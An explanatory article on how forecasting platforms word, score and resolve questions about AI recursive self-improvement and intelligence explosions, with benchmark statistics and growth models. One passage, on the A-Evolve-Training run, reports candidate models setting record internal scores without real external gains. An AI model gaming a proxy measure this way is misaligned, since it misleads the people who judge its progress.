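# Forecasting questions about recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion: wording, resolution and payout

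## How forecasting questions work and what these ones ask

Forecasting platforms are websites where people assign probabilities to future events and later gain or lose money, play money or points depending on how well they did. Several of them have questions about whether and when artificial intelligence will improve itself, go through an "intelligence explosion" or design its own successor. Each question has written rules, called resolution criteria, that define what counts as a YES. These rules are mostly a formality for an election, but they almost entirely determine the answer for an intelligence explosion, because the term describes a process and the platform has to settle on a yes or a no.

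Manifold's *Will there be an intelligence explosion before 2035?* is a typical case. Its probability was 59% with 12 traders on 9 January 2025, and 78% with 15 traders in a copy of the page from 30 October 2025. It resolves YES if AI passes the threshold of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly the ability to do most intellectual work as well as people), enters a rapid cycle of self-improvement, comes to "vastly exceed" human ability in most fields of thought, and changes society profoundly. A brief leap followed by a plateau does not count. There is no agreed date on which such a process begins, and no unit for measuring "vastly". Resolution requires "strong" evidence, such as a broad consensus of experts, but the question's author does not name the experts or say who would count them.

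### Three ideas that are easy to run together

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), he argued that a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" could design better machines, because designing machines is one of those activities. He concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" and that human intelligence would be "left far behind" (as reprinted by Gizmodo).

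Good's argument doesn't include a rate of improvement. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes room for one by recasting Good's paragraph in terms of "cognitive reinvestment". A system uses its thinking to improve itself, and the return is how much more thinking it can then do. A toy calculation shows why the rate matters. Suppose the first round of redesign makes a system 10% better. If each later round adds half as much as the one before, because the remaining improvements are harder to find, the gains run 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and never total more than 20%. If every round instead multiplies ability by 1.1, ability doubles in a little over seven rounds, and if the rounds also get shorter, growth keeps speeding up.

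Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves AI systems, and the improved systems are better at making the next improvement. An intelligence explosion is a period in which this process makes capability rise faster and faster, far beyond human level. As the halving case shows, recursive self-improvement can occur and then taper off without causing an intelligence explosion.

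An AI designs its successor when it does all or most of the work of designing and training a more capable system. This can happen without recursive self-improvement, since it might happen only once and the successor might be no better at design than its maker. Recursive self-improvement could also proceed through thousands of small contributions, with people in between, without any single system designing a whole successor.

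Question writers have not settled on one test either. Another Manifold question asks about a *software* intelligence explosion, driven by better algorithms and training methods rather than more or better chips. The explosion must happen within a continuous five-year window that ends before 2040, and the question's creator, or someone they appoint, will judge whether it did.

### The platforms in late 2026

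Anyone can write a question on Manifold, and no editor has to approve it before trading starts. Users trade in mana (Ṁ), a play currency that can't be exchanged for cash, and new users start with Ṁ1,000. Whoever wrote the question normally resolves it, which means declaring the official answer, and may use personal judgment. Moderators overturn the result only in exceptional circumstances.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin founded Metaculus. Any user may propose a question, but moderators select and edit the proposals, and only administrators can resolve the questions. Forecasters enter a probability and later receive a score. They stake nothing, though some tournaments pay cash prizes to the most accurate. Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question and suggests asking instead about the country's future score in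 a named annual report. "When will there be an intelligence explosion?" is too vague in the same way until someone ties it to a published measure.

Kalshi and Polymarket write their own contracts, which people trade with real money. According to the research firm TRM Labs, cited in The Nation's *How Prediction Markets Are Taking Control of Everything*, monthly trading across prediction markets rose from $1.2 billion in early 2025 to more than $20 billion in January 2026. Very little of it concerns AI. An analysis in Asterisk (2026), by a former chief technology officer of Metaculus who now runs a forecasting company, attributes roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume to sports, and over 80% of Polymarket's to sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections. It found dozens of AI markets with $25 million in volume, mostly on which laboratory will have the top model on a given date. Kalshi settles its weekly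 "best AI" contracts by the rankings on Arena, a site where users vote for the model they prefer. The rankings are a poor measure of capability, but they provide the public number on a known day that a contract needs.

The law on real-money sites is still changing. The US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a final rule on data reporting for event contracts on 23 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *CFTC Finalizes Event-Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026). On the same day, Jarvis (2026), in *CFTC's Prediction Market Plan Under White House Review*, reported that a broader rule on prediction markets had gone to the White House. At the state level, Gouker (2026), in *Can Prediction Markets Thread The Needle On State Taxation And Regulation?*, describes recent losses in court and reports that Kalshi paused in Utah and won a reprieve in New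 York.

The questions about self-improvement are mostly on sites where no money is at stake, and it is unclear whether this affects their accuracy. In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, Servan-Schreiber (2026) says that an experiment he ran more than twenty years ago disproved the idea that forecasts need cash behind them, though he has made his living from prediction markets ever since. Asterisk could not compare the accuracy of real-money sites with that of Manifold or Metaculus, because too few questions overlap. Within the real-money sites, higher volume was associated with better accuracy for markets lasting 90 days or more, but there was no significant relation for shorter ones. A question that runs to 2035 on Ṁ685 is very different from the markets in that sample.

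### Prices and community predictions

A YES share on Manifold pays 1 mana (Ṁ1) if the question resolves YES and nothing if it resolves NO. At a price of 78%, the share costs about Ṁ0.78. A trader who thinks the chance is 85% expects to gain about Ṁ0.07 per share and buys YES, which raises the price. A trader who thinks it is 60% buys NO, which lowers the price. The current price reflects the balance of these trades so far, and traders with more mana can move it further.

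The price is also a probability that the question will *resolve* YES, which is not quite the probability that the event will happen. A trader might think that an intelligence explosion before 2035 has a 60% chance of happening, that the resolver would recognise a real one 80% of the time, and that the question has a 10% chance of mistakenly resolving YES if there is none. The right price for that trader is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 52%.

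Changes in a forecast are easier to interpret when the question has a plain threshold. When the Pentagon declared the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026, Polymarket's probability that the company would reach a $500 billion valuation that year fell from 90% to 76%, then recovered to 83%, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reported in March. Those changes are easy to read as a response to news about Anthropic. The rise from 59% to 78% on the explosion question is harder to interpret. It could reflect new beliefs about AI, a more generous reading of "strong evidence", or the activity of just one of the three extra traders.

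The Metaculus community prediction is a weighted median of forecasters' probabilities, not a market price. The site uses each forecaster's most recent probability and gives newer ones more weight. In the site's example, two forecasters at 80% and 60% produce a prediction of 70%, and a third at 20% moves it to 60%. If the third had said 1%, it would still be 60%. Being richer or more certain does not give a forecaster more weight. By default, a forecast expires after a tenth of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster renews it, so on a question open for ten years, a forecast lasts about one year.

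### From opening to annulment

A Metaculus question moves from draft to review to "upcoming", and forecasting starts on the open date. After that, the site strongly discourages changes to the wording because people have already made forecasts based on it. On Manifold, a question's creator pays a fee, which becomes the first pool of mana for others to trade against.

Next, the question closes, but this doesn't decide the answer. On Manifold, closing stops trading, though the creator can reopen the question and move the date. Resolution is the official decision on the answer. A yes-or-no question normally resolves as YES or NO, though Manifold also permits a percentage in between, and other questions resolve as a date or a number. Winners then receive their winnings, or on Metaculus, forecasters receive their scores. Platforms differ in who decides the answer. According to Astral Codex Ten,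 a staff member decides at Kalshi, while holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote at Polymarket, and both methods have produced disputes.

Since April 2023, Metaculus has used two labels for questions it can't resolve with an answer: "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question is not. Forecasters get no score in either case. Metaculus gives *When will a fusion reactor reach ignition?* as an example of a question to annul, because the author did not define ignition, and its meaning varies with the researchers, the fusion method and what counts as energy input and output. "Intelligence explosion" has the same problem, and there is less physics to help define it.

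Manifold cancels a question by resolving it N/A, which only moderators and staff can do. Traders get their mana back, and anyone who had already sold at a profit loses that profit, even if this takes their balance below zero. Under Manifold's rules for moderators, N/A is the last resort when a question's creator has disappeared and three moderators cannot agree on how to read the criteria. Real-money sites also cancel questions. The Nation reports that after air strikes killed Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, Kalshi refunded $54 million in bets on when he would lose power, on the ground that it did not allow betting on death, and that the people who had been right were furious.

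### How a logarithmic score works

Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what then happened. Its "Baseline score", described in the *Scores FAQ*, is scaled so that a forecast of 50% earns 0 and certainty in the right answer earns 100. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to the correct answer. Suppose a forecaster believes there is an 80% chance of YES. Entering 80% earns 68 points if the answer is YES and loses 132 if it is NO, so the expected score is 0.8 × 68 − 0.2 × 132, or 28 points. Entering 90% raises the gain to 85 but the loss to 232, and the expected score drops to 21. At 99%, the loss is 564 and the expected score is −34. Entering 70% lowers the expected score only to 24.

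Forecasters get the highest expected log score by reporting what they believe. If q is the belief and p the forecast, the expected score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and its slope, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only where p = q. Statisticians call a rule with this property *proper*. A rule whose score is the probability given to the right answer is not proper. For the roll of a six on a fair die, it gives a forecast of 5% a higher expected score than the true 17%.

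Questions of the form "before 2035" need another scoring rule because they can resolve YES early but NO only at the end. A forecaster could exploit that by saying 99% at first and drifting down later, whatever they believed. Metaculus therefore averages scores over the question's whole scheduled life and counts the time after an early resolution as zero. If a ten-year question resolves YES after two years, someone who said 80% throughout gets 68 × 2/10, or about 14 points. If it had run the full ten years and resolved NO, the same forecast would have scored −132.

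### The six parts of a question

Every forecasting question has six parts, though its author may not write them all down. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?* includes most of them in a few lines.

| Part | What it fixes | In the Olympiad question |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What has to happen | An AI succeeds at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
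| Threshold | How much of it is enough | A gold medal |
| Admissible evidence | What may prove it | An acknowledgement by "either Eliezer or Paul" |
| Resolver | Who declares the answer | Manifold itself |
| Deadline | By when | End of 2025, with the contests of 2023, 2024 and 2025 qualifying |
| Default answer | What happens if the evidence is missing or unclear | NO, by implication |

The two named people are Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. The question resolves on their word, not on the medal, so in principle an AI could win gold and the question could still resolve NO. Nobody worried much about this, because an Olympiad has published problems and a cut-off score, so either man could check the result. Manifold still had to clarify the title in July 2024, changing "by 2025" to "by the end of 2025". Metaculus avoids this ambiguity with a site-wide rule that "before"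 a date means before the first moment of that date in Coordinated Universal Time.

Metaculus also has a standing definition of a "credible source", which covers journalistic and academic articles and statements by bodies with direct knowledge, provided there is no significant controversy about whether they are correct. That condition is easy to meet for an Olympiad medal, but it may be the hardest one to meet for a claim that an intelligence explosion has begun.

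Question writers tend to treat the default resolution as an afterthought. The explosion question resolves NO if there is no consensus or compelling evidence by 1 January 2035, so NO traders are paid whether no explosion has happened or experts are still arguing about it. Another Manifold question, on the year by which AI will reach a certain level of problem-solving, becomes "Not Applicable" if nothing has met the criteria by 2035. Traders who expect it never to happen therefore have nothing to win, and the prices show only *when* it will come, assuming it comes at all. (Manifold now tells creators not to count on N/A being available.) The same default would do more harm on a yes-or-no question, because only YES could ever pay out. Metaculus annuls questions with no clear way to resolve NO, even when the event has happened, because forecasters who noticed the pattern would otherwise raise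 their probabilities on every similar question. Manifold takes the milder step of removing the question's ranking and may also stop its subsidy. Its example of a question that can never resolve is "Will all humans die by AI?"

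## Tests for recursive self-improvement

People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean either that AI systems replace the human researchers who develop AI and then develop better AI, or that a system rewrites itself. A forum post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, calls the first "easy" and the second "hard". GPT-5 training GPT-6 from scratch would be the easy kind. For the hard kind, GPT-5 would have to change its own architecture, not only its weights, and become more efficient while keeping the same memories and goals. The post suggests that neural networks may never be able to do this.

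The answer to a question can depend on whether "recursive self-improvement" means AI replacing human researchers or an AI rewriting itself. Suppose that in 2028 a laboratory's AI agents do all of its research and train three models in a row, each better than the last. The answer is YES under the replacement definition but NO under the self-rewriting definition, because no model altered itself. Now suppose instead that a coding agent spends a month editing its own program and gets steadily better at it, while the laboratory's researchers carry on as before. The answer is then NO under the replacement definition and YES under the self-rewriting definition.

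AI companies mostly use "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI replacing humans in AI research and development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* discusses systems "fully building their own successors", and OpenAI's definition, given in the background to Manifold's *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level*, is "fully automated AI R&D". Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) applies the phrase to laboratories that automate large fractions of their research and engineering. Journalists use such terms more loosely. Fortune (2025), reporting OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's claim that "the takeoff has started", explained "takeoff" as the moment AI begins to self-improve. In May 2026, Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* reported that recursive self-improvement "may already be underway", with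 humans still in the loop.

One reply to the forum post called recursive self-improvement a continuum. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, writes most of the code used to improve it, so a yes-or-no question needs to specify how small the human role must be for the process to count. Most existing questions don't do this well.

### Replacing the researchers

Manifold's *When will AI be better than humans at AI research?* has "(Self-Improving AI)" in its title, but its criteria don't require the AI to improve any AI system. They require it to do everything a current AI researcher does, from having ideas to writing papers, and to do it better than the average researcher who works without AI. Skill in one field of AI research is enough, so the question would resolve YES if an AI beat the average specialist in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), even if that AI had never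 trained a model. On 25 March 2026, traders gave a 60% chance that the criteria would be met before 2030.

The same criteria could also miss actual recursive self-improvement. They include "brainstorming with coworkers", and one trader pointed out that an AI might produce a better algorithm and a paper on request without brainstorming with anybody. That AI would fail the test. Another trader sold out of the market because the criteria were too subjective.

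Some questions are worded more loosely. Manifold's *Major progress will be made on building AI systems* concerns "major progress" on systems that autonomously build better AI systems, and its probability was 74% in a copy from September 2025. Researchers could make major progress every year without ever building such a system. Manifold's *Most improvements in best AI systems direct result of the prior generation* depends on the share of improvements that come directly from the previous generation of AI. This is closer to recursion, but it doesn't measure how fast AI improves. AI could account for 90% of the improvements in a year with hardly any.

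Speed matters because recursive self-improvement can be very slow. *Forecast*, a post that predicts recursively self-improving AI in 2033, derives a doubling time of about 100 years for the system's capacity. At that rate, a 5% gain takes seven years. Traders who bought YES because they expected an explosion could win even though almost nothing had changed.

### Three cycles of at least 5%

Nicholas Zinner's question, Manifold's *When will an AI system complete 3 autonomous self-improvement cycles*, is far more specific. It has five conditions:

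- A single AI system identifies changes to its own training, architecture or inference pipeline (the machinery that turns a trained model into answers) and makes those changes itself.
- Each cycle of changes produces a gain of at least 5% on a "standardized benchmark".
- The system completes three cycles in sequence, with no human intervention between them.
- The system works out for itself what type of change to make. Picking from a menu that people designed does not count.
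- Someone independent verifies the result.

In a copy dated 25 March 2026, the market's probability of this happening was 26% before October 2027, 50% before December 2029 and 89% before December 2035. Only two traders had taken part. The question links to a methodology on a site called Future Shock, whose prediction is July 2027, give or take six months.

These conditions rule out a lot of hype, but they test the size of each gain, not whether the gains are growing. A system with successive gains of 9%, 7% and 5% passes even though its gains are shrinking, while a system with gains of 3%, 4% and 6% fails even though it is accelerating. If the accelerating system then gained 9% and 13%, its last three gains would meet the conditions, and the question would resolve correctly but two cycles late. The wrong resolution for the slowing system is permanent, because a market that has resolved YES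 does not reopen when the next two gains are 3% and 1%.

The total gain required is also small, because three gains of 5% compound to 15.8%. A system that initially solves 60% of a benchmark's tasks would need to reach about 69.5%. Gains of that size are too small to be called an explosion, and AI developers get them without any recursion.

That calculation treats 5% as a relative gain, but the criteria don't specify whether it is relative or in percentage points, so two honest people could resolve the question in opposite ways from the same result. If it means percentage points, the same system has to go from 60% to 75%. The difference is larger on a hard benchmark, where a system that starts at 10% would reach 11.6% after three relative gains but 25% after three gains of five points.

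The phrase "a single AI system" is also ambiguous. If one model trains a new one from scratch, and that model trains another, this could count as one system completing several cycles or as several systems completing one each. A strict reader would choose the second interpretation, which excludes recursive self-improvement through models that train their replacements, the kind the laboratories care about.

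"No human intervention" is easier to check than other definitions of autonomy. In Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?*, three judges decide whether people's hands-on contribution to each of the top 20 AI research papers of December 2026 would fit into fewer than ten short instructions. People may still approve or reject the work at natural checkpoints. At least ten of the 20 papers must qualify, and the probability was 11% in a copy of 24 March 2026. Zinner's condition has no such allowance. An engineer who restarted a crashed server between the second and third cycles would arguably break the sequence, although months of human preparation before the first cycle would not count as intervention.

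### Benchmark noise and ceilings

A benchmark score depends partly on luck. If a system has a 60% chance of solving each of 500 tasks, its score will typically miss 60% by about 2.2 percentage points in either direction (the standard error, √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500)). The standard error of the difference between two independent runs is √2 times as large, or about 3.1 points. Zinner's question requires a relative gain of 5%, which from a start of 60% is 3 points, slightly less than that standard error.

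An unimproved system would therefore show a gain of 3 points or more about once in six tries. Three such gains in a row are much less likely, because each new score has to beat one that was already high by chance. The last score would have to be at least 9 points above the first, which would happen by chance less than once in 500 attempts.

Noise is a bigger problem when the improvement is real. Suppose a system truly gains exactly 5% in every cycle, which just meets the standard. It passes only if the random error in its four scores (one at the start and one after each cycle) rises every time. Four random numbers are in ascending order one time in 24, so the system would fail about 96% of the time. A system needs true gains well above 5% to pass reliably.

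Luck can still inflate scores. If a system makes ten versions of itself, none better than the original, and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be about 3.4 points too high on average. This can produce a false gain in every cycle if the verifier runs a fresh baseline each time, but only once if the verifier uses the winner's score as the next baseline.

Using about 2,100 tasks instead of 500 would bring the standard error of the difference down to 1.5 points, half the required gain. Comparing the two versions task by task also reduces it. If the new version solves 30 tasks that the old one missed, misses 15 that the old one solved, and matches it on the other 455, the gain is still 3 points but its standard error is only 1.3 points. The question's criteria include neither precaution, so they depend on how careful the independent verifier is.

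The test is too hard for systems that already score well. A score can't exceed 100%, so a relative gain of 5% is impossible for a system that starts above 95.2%, and three consecutive gains of 5% are impossible for one that starts above 86.4%. A system that went from 95% to 97.5% would have halved its errors, but this would count as a gain of only 2.6%. Since the criteria don't name a benchmark, someone could switch to a harder one, but they could also pick whichever benchmark gives the answer they want.

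### Gain per unit of compute

Zinner's conditions do not test whether each improved system is better at making the next improvement. A stricter test would try to measure this directly by requiring that the gain per unit of computing power not fall from one cycle to the next. Here is how some made-up cases do under both tests, with compute in arbitrary units.

| Gains in three cycles | Compute used | Gain per unit | Three-cycle rule | Gain-per-compute rule |
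|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9%, 7%, 5% | 1, 1, 1 | 9, 7, 5 | Pass | Fail |
| 3%, 4%, 6% | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 4, 6 | Fail | Pass |
| 5%, 5%, 5% | 1, 4, 16 | 5, 1.25, 0.31 | Pass | Fail |
| 9%, 7%, 5% | 10, 7, 4 | 0.9, 1, 1.25 | Pass | Pass |

The apparently steady progress of the system in the third row comes from using more and more hardware. The system in the last row is getting more out of each unit of compute, although its progress appears to be slowing.

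*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes a comparison of 34 ways to get better answers from a model by letting it think longer, check itself or debate with copies. The best gain was 7.1 points, at roughly 20 times the compute. Zinner's criteria count changes to the inference pipeline, so a system that discovered this method by itself could complete one of its three cycles just by using more compute.

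The gain-per-compute rule may be too strict. *The low hanging fruit of AI self-improvement* describes self-improvement as an S-curve that plots intelligence output against intelligence input. AIs are too dumb to help much at the start, and further improvements are very hard to find at the end, but in between the process is "super-critical". The return on each extra unit of input starts to fall halfway up such a curve. If it falls from three units to two, the rule would already have resolved NO, even though the system still gets back more than it puts in.

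Measuring any of this would require unusual access. Someone would need a full account of the compute used in each cycle, including compute for failed experiments, for running the AI researchers and for training any new model. They would also need a single benchmark on which scores can keep rising, kept from the system so that it could not train on the answers. Finally, they would need to agree on a unit of gain, because the choice can change the result. Anthropic reports that successive Claude models went from making a piece of training code about 3 times faster to making it about 52 times faster. Suppose, for illustration, that the later model used ten times as much compute. The speed-up grew 17-fold, so the gain per unit of compute rose, but if gains are counted in doublings, they grew only 3.6-fold, from 1.6 to 5.7, and the gain per unit of compute fell.

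Even a perfect account would not show whether returns fell because the system stopped getting better at research or because it used up the easy ideas. A control experiment could separate the two by having the original and improved systems each attempt the next improvement after the first cycle, with the same code and compute. If the improved system gains 4% and the original gains 2%, the first cycle made the second more productive, even if both gains are smaller than the first cycle's. The experiment would roughly double the cost of the cycle, and a laboratory racing its competitors has little reason to pay for it. Chen and colleagues found essentially no technical literature on auditable evidence of what a training loop is and isn't improving.

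### What existing systems would pass

The loosest wording was arguably out of date by 2023. On 3 May that year, NMorrison (2023) posted the question *Before July 1, 2023, will an agentized-LLM system improve itself?* on Metaculus. An "agentized" language model runs inside a program that lets it plan, use tools and act in a loop. The question drew 226 forecasters and 51 comments. The community prediction ended at 1%, and the question resolved No on 5 July.

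Metaculus gave the community a Baseline score of 81.3, which a constant forecast of about 12% would have earned. A constant forecast of 1% would have earned about 98.6, so forecasters may have been less sure at the beginning. Metaculus also carried a conditional question, *When will agentized-LLMs first cause harm?* (2023), for the case in which such a system had improved itself by July and the case in which it had not.

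Self-Refine and Reflexion, both from 2023, are methods in which a language model criticises and revises its own work. Chen and colleagues class both as self-improvement that lasts only until the task ends. If improving a draft counted, the answer in July 2023 would have been Yes, so a resolution of No makes sense only if "improve itself" meant a lasting change to the system.

A similar gap appeared in 2026. In March, Manifold's page for the three-cycle market listed "Will AI be Recursively Self Improving by mid 2026?" among its related questions, at 10%. In May, a trader who followed Semafor's usage could have argued for YES. Chen and colleagues published their survey in July, just after the deadline, and concluded that a shortage of reliable feedback, the tendency of self-training to degrade, and compute still limited open-ended recursive self-improvement. They use that term only for a system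 that changes both itself and the criteria or machinery of improvement. Nearly everything they surveyed improves against a fixed outside test, with people auditing the results.

Several of those systems would satisfy a question about "AI that improves AI". Google's AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that evolves programs and keeps the ones that score best, found faster matrix-multiplication routines and better data-centre scheduling, which Google used in its own AI infrastructure. AlphaEvolve therefore sped up AI development, but the gains came from solving separate engineering problems, not from three successive changes to AlphaEvolve itself. Older systems would qualify too, such as AlphaGo Zero, which Scientific American mentions. It learned Go by playing itself millions of times and defeated earlier versions of AlphaGo, but it would fail Zinner's ban on menus because people designed its learning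 procedure.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, tests the new versions on coding benchmarks and keeps an archive of them to build on, is a harder case. According to Fortune, its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, rose from 20% to 50% in 80 generations. That is an average relative gain of about 1.2% per generation, which fails the 5% condition. If the generations are grouped in fives, the average gain is 5.9% per group, which passes. Zinner's criteria don't define a cycle, so the same experiment could resolve the question either way. The agent would probably fail the gain-per-compute rule eventually, since a score can't keep multiplying as it approaches 100%, though that could reflect a limit of the benchmark rather than of the agent.

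Chen and colleagues consider A-Evolve-Training the closest published system to an AI that develops models from end to end. It ran all the post-training (the tuning that follows initial training) of a 30-billion-parameter model. The system proposed changes to the data and the recipe, launched training runs, and used the results to choose which changes to keep. It did this for four rounds over several weeks with no human in the loop. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, compared with 0.87 for the best human entry, and came 8th of roughly 4,000.

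The system ran four rounds without a human, which is more than Zinner's question requires. The 5% condition is harder to meet, because to end at 0.86 after three gains of that size, the model would have had to start those rounds at 0.74 or lower. The system was also post-training a model within an objective and a search space that people had set, so it is hard to say that it chose changes to "its own" training. It would pass as automated AI research, but it would pass as recursion only if the model it trained took over the next round and did it better.

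One episode from that run is relevant to every test that uses a benchmark. Partway through, candidate models set record scores on the system's internal measure without improving on the external one. The system detected this and began to treat a high internal score as evidence against a candidate. If a forecasting question had relied on the internal measure, those records would have counted as gains.

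## Tests for an intelligence explosion

An AI system could pass a test for recursive self-improvement while improving more slowly every year. An intelligence explosion requires the improvement to speed up, and economists have a simple model of when it would:

dS/dt ÷ S = k · R^λ · S^(−β)

S is the level of software, meaning how much ability developers get from a given amount of computing power. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability, S doubles. The left-hand side is the proportional growth rate of S. R is research effort, and k is a constant that sets the units. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. At λ = 0.5, doubling effort makes S grow only 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. At β =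 0.5, each doubling of S cuts the growth rate by 29% if effort stays the same.

While people do the research, research effort (R) depends on hiring. If AI does it, better software also increases R. If doubling S doubles R, the growth rate is proportional to S^(λ−β), which rises with S only if λ is greater than β. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) builds on this equation, which comes from economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation.

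The ratio λ/β determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly it does so. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling of software takes about 7% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 7.6 months (the pace of a threefold gain per year), the equation gives infinitely good software after a little over nine years. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, the ratio is the same, but reaching that point takes more than eighteen years.

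Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as capabilities going to infinity in finite time, so no forecasting question could resolve YES under their definition. They instead test for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI speeds up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. In a note for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of the researchers explain that they avoided "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people use it for any feedback and others only for full autonomy or faster-than-exponential growth.

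### Whether the condition holds today

Progress is steady when growth in research effort exactly offsets the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In that case, λ/β equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues put both at about threefold a year, so their estimate of the ratio is 1, which is the threshold.

This estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. The figures they collect for algorithmic progress run from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year. If research effort still grows threefold, the ratio is about 0.4 at the bottom of that range and 2.1 at the top. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimated such returns in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, found suggestive but highly uncertain evidence that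 the returns are increasing, and argued for targeted experiments because the existing data are weak.

Even a ratio somewhat above 1 might not be enough, because research effort doesn't yet double when software does. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point raised research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make the company's research at least 15% more productive.

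Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineering at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain, which the economists consider very likely too high. Spread over 16 points, that gain is 9% per point. But this is an average over a period in which the effect was probably growing. If the whole gain came in the last eight points, the recent figure would be 19%, which is above the threshold.

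Research also needs experiments, and better software doesn't by itself produce more chips. According to one estimate in the economists' paper, about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If thinking and experimental compute contribute equally to research effort, doubling the thinking alone raises effort by only 41%, and λ/β has to exceed 2 for an intelligence explosion. Nobody knows how far one can replace the other. Cunningham and colleagues cite an attempt to measure this, but it was inconclusive. The METR note lists several such bottlenecks, but it doesn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration".

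### Two questions compared

Neither of Manifold's two main questions on an explosion includes this condition. The user MalachiteEagle wrote "Will there be an intelligence explosion before 2035?" and Dulaman wrote "Software Intelligence Explosion by 2040?", which stood at 66% in a copy from 7 February 2026.

| Clause | MalachiteEagle, before 2035 | Dulaman, before 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | AI has reached AGI | None |
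| Size | AI "vastly" exceeds people in most cognitive fields | At least a 100-fold software gain within five years |
| Role of AI | A rapid self-improvement cycle, which people may assist | AI does roughly 50–80% or more of frontier research work |
| Role of hardware | Any | Allowed, but software must be the main driver |
| Shape of progress | Sustained and accelerating | No explicit measure |
| Effect on society | Profound | None required |
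| Time of judgement | During the explosion or after it | Normally after the deadline, with hindsight |
| Unclear evidence | NO | NO |

MalachiteEagle's question is the only one that explicitly requires accelerating returns, but it doesn't specify a number. Its examples of evidence also set very different standards. One is language models that train themselves on synthetic data, even with some human help. Laboratories have trained models partly on text from other models for years, so a lenient resolver could have accepted this evidence from the start. Another is a series of models that each surpass the "collective intelligence (AI or human)" behind the previous one. A strict resolver could take this to mean that each new model must outthink the laboratory's whole staff and all its AI agents combined.

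The two questions can easily resolve differently. If capability rises sharply because AI designs better chips and builds factories to make them, MalachiteEagle's question could resolve YES while Dulaman's resolves NO, because software was not the main driver.

An explosion could also be confined to programming, mathematics and algorithm design, where results are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow explosion would fail MalachiteEagle's requirement of superiority in most cognitive fields. It is unclear whether it would meet Dulaman's criteria, which exclude narrow explosions, such as those in chip layout or protein folding, but include AI research among the areas where the gain has to appear.

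A temporary burst of progress is the opposite case. If training a model consists of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient but cannot improve the other, total compute falls from 2 units to 1.01. The overall gain is less than twofold, and further work on the same process adds almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". A larger spurt, in which AI could improve nearly everything, might reach 100-fold before it stopped. That would satisfy Dulaman's question but not MalachiteEagle's, which excludes a leap followed by stagnation.

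### A hundredfold gain at the ordinary rate

Dulaman's threshold of 100-fold in five years works out at only 2.51-fold a year. Most of the estimates of ordinary progress below come from the economists' paper. The ninefold figure multiplies two annual rates from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought. Training algorithms give a threefold gain, and "post-training enhancements" such as better prompting and tool use give another threefold gain, on Anthropic's informal estimate.

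| What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Gain in five years | Time to reach 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5× | 8× | 11.4 years |
| Initial training, largest models | 2.5× | 98× | 5.0 years |
| Initial training, overall | 3× | 243× | 4.2 years |
| All software, lower estimate | 3.5× | 525× | 3.7 years |
| Training algorithms and post-training enhancements | 9× | 59,000× | 2.1 years |
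| All software, higher estimate | 10× | 100,000× | 2.0 years |

Four of the six rates pass the threshold without any acceleration, and a fifth falls just short. Dulaman's definition of software includes data, training methods, scaffolding and agents, so the broader and faster estimates are the relevant ones. Past progress would arguably qualify too. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match GPT-2's performance in initial training fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, an average of 2.55-fold a year, or 108-fold in five years.

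The criteria count a 100-fold saving "relative to 2025-era baselines" as evidence for YES, which may make the threshold even easier to meet. If the resolver measures from 2025 instead of the start of the five-year window, even progress of 1.5-fold a year would reach 100-fold by about 2037.

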